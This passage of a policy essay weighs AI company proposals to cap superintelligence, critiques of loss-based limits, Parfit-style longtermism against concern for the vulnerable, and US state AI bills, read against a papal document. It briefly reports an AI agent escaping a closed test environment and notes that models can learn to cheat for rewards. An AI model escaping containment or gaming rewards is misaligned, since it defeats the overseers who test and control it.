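On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a general proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains its two principles. The first is to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI also disclosed that in September it had stopped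 training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment.

Altman and Brockman go further than alignment researchers often do. They argue that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Leo also thinks that giving machines good values is not enough, but he worries about who chose those values, while Altman and Brockman worry that people could not supervise the system whoever chose them.

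Anthropic announced limits of its own on the same day, and Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei feared that AI might soon build more powerful versions of itself without human involvement.

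Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he found serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

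Kaplan expects that companies would do more reinforcement learning if they capped only pretraining, and this may be more dangerous. Models can learn to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI would not be equivalent to the same figure at Anthropic.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading private models behave similarly, which he thinks is far from certain, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. It might take less, because companies would put more effort into improvements the cap didn't restrict.

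These proposals would slow the training of more powerful models, which nothing in paragraph 106 would do. But they are weaker on the public discussion and shared standards Leo asked for, and a few executives comparing private scores falls some way short of both. According to Constantin, OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but doesn't specify in its proposal where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Kaplan does at least propose outside evaluators who would work inside the companies.

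A limit could also entrench the companies that agreed to it. If the leading companies all stopped at the same level and nobody else could lawfully pass it, they would keep their customers without innovating. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition authorities would have to treat an agreement on safety differently from an agreement on prices, and watch that companies did not use a safety agreement to fix prices.

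A limit also would not hold for long if only a few companies accepted it. If the best private models stopped improving tomorrow and Moonshot kept its present pace, its open-weight models would match them in about three months. A limit that lasted for years would need Chinese developers to join. This is one reason a pope might be useful, since he leads a Church with members in almost every country and does not sell AI models.

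Even a limit that everyone obeyed would do little for claims handlers. Pachocki wants to tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor AI, and software could stay well below that threshold and still replace most of the staff in an insurance office. Workers would gain time only if the limit stopped AI before it gained the abilities that threaten their jobs, and companies already sell AI with those abilities for customer service.

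### The most vulnerable, or the most people

Someone with a fixed budget still has to decide what to fund first. Leo would judge a choice by how it affects the most vulnerable, whereas many people who fear catastrophe start from the number of lives at stake, including those of people not yet born.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for counting future lives in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the reverse. His reason was that survivors could rebuild and have descendants for perhaps hundreds of millions of years, while extinction would prevent all of those lives.

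About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for only 10,000 years, 1.3 trillion people would be born, and lowering the chance of extinction this century by one in a million would save 1.3 million lives on average. Almost nothing done for people alive today can match that. But nobody can tell whether a research grant lowers the risk by one in a million, has no effect or raises it slightly, so letting such guesses decide everything will favour whoever guesses most boldly.

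Leo agrees that the living have obligations to later generations (paragraphs 76 and 83). This view rules out the crudest version of the preferential option for the poor, which would count only people suffering now. It does not commit him to Parfit's conclusion, because a duty to leave one's descendants a decent world differs from a duty to make sure that as many descendants as possible exist. For example, parents who have two children do not wrong anyone by not having three more.

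Catholic teaching also resists treating people as quantities. If everyone has a worth that nothing can reduce, a government cannot abandon injured workers because a larger group elsewhere would gain slightly more from the money. Numbers still matter, though, since the Church's conditions for a just war include weighing the harm a war would do against the harm it would prevent.

People who fear extinction could appeal to Leo's principle rather than reject it. Future generations cannot vote, strike, sue or speak to a journalist, so by some measures nobody is more vulnerable. This is a good argument for giving them weight in public decisions, but a weaker one for putting them first, because a child in a cobalt mine is certainly suffering, while someone born in 2200 may be richer and safer than anyone today.

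In paragraph 213 Leo cites the Catholic author J. R. R. Tolkien. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the wizard Gandalf tells his companions that it is not their part "to master all the tides of the world". He says they should do what they can in their own time and root out the evil in the fields they know, so that later generations have clean earth to farm.

Gandalf tells his listeners to deal with the evils within their reach and trust others to deal with the rest. This advice sounds like a rebuke to anyone who tries to calculate how to save a trillion people. On that reading, concern for the moderators in Nairobi takes priority over concern about superintelligence.

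But Gandalf is speaking at a council of war about an enemy who is about to conquer the whole world, and the evils he sets aside are those of later ages. His companions then march against a far stronger army to give two hobbits time to destroy the Ring, a weapon they have refused to use because it would corrupt whoever wielded it. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control in 2027 would place that danger in the fields people know, while someone who expects it in 2100, if ever, would place it among the tides. The passage therefore gives less guidance on priorities than it seems to, because much depends on the forecast.

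Ranking the two concerns matters most to people deciding where to donate or which career to choose. A legislature can pass a law on hiring software and another on pathogens in the same month, and campaigners with different priorities can support both.

### Campaigns for and against actual bills

Such an alliance formed around California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organisation had published the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Economic Security California Action, which belongs to a network best known for promoting a guaranteed income. The bill included measures for both groups. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The state would also have planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers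 and small companies that could not afford their own.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. Defenders of open models were uneasy about its shutdown requirement, because a developer can't shut down a model that other people have downloaded. Mozilla raised concerns, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the requirement to models still under the developer's control.

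Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering whether they were used for high-risk decisions. Critics of catastrophe warnings might have made a similar objection. Twelve days before the veto, he had signed two bills restricting digital copies of performers, which SAG-AFTRA wanted in order to protect its members' jobs. The union had also wanted the vetoed bill, which addressed catastrophic risk.

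The results reversed a year later. Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a milder successor, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers and keeps the plan for CalCompute, but does not require outside audits. About two weeks later he vetoed Senate Bill 7, which the California Labor Federation had sponsored. That bill would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Leo later asked for something similar in paragraph 164, that people be able to understand and contest decisions.

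The broadest coalition formed to stop a budget bill, passed by the US House of Representatives in May 2025, that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed it because states were writing rules on workplace surveillance and driverless trucks. Safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed it because Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk and the states might. Child-protection campaigners and 40 state attorneys general joined them.

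That June, the chairmen of six of the American bishops' committees also sent Congress a letter on AI. It covered work, the family, the poor and war, but consisted mostly of principles, which on their own are easier for senators to praise than to vote on.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The coalition's members could disagree about whether unemployment or extinction was worse, as long as they agreed that states should remain free to act on either. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
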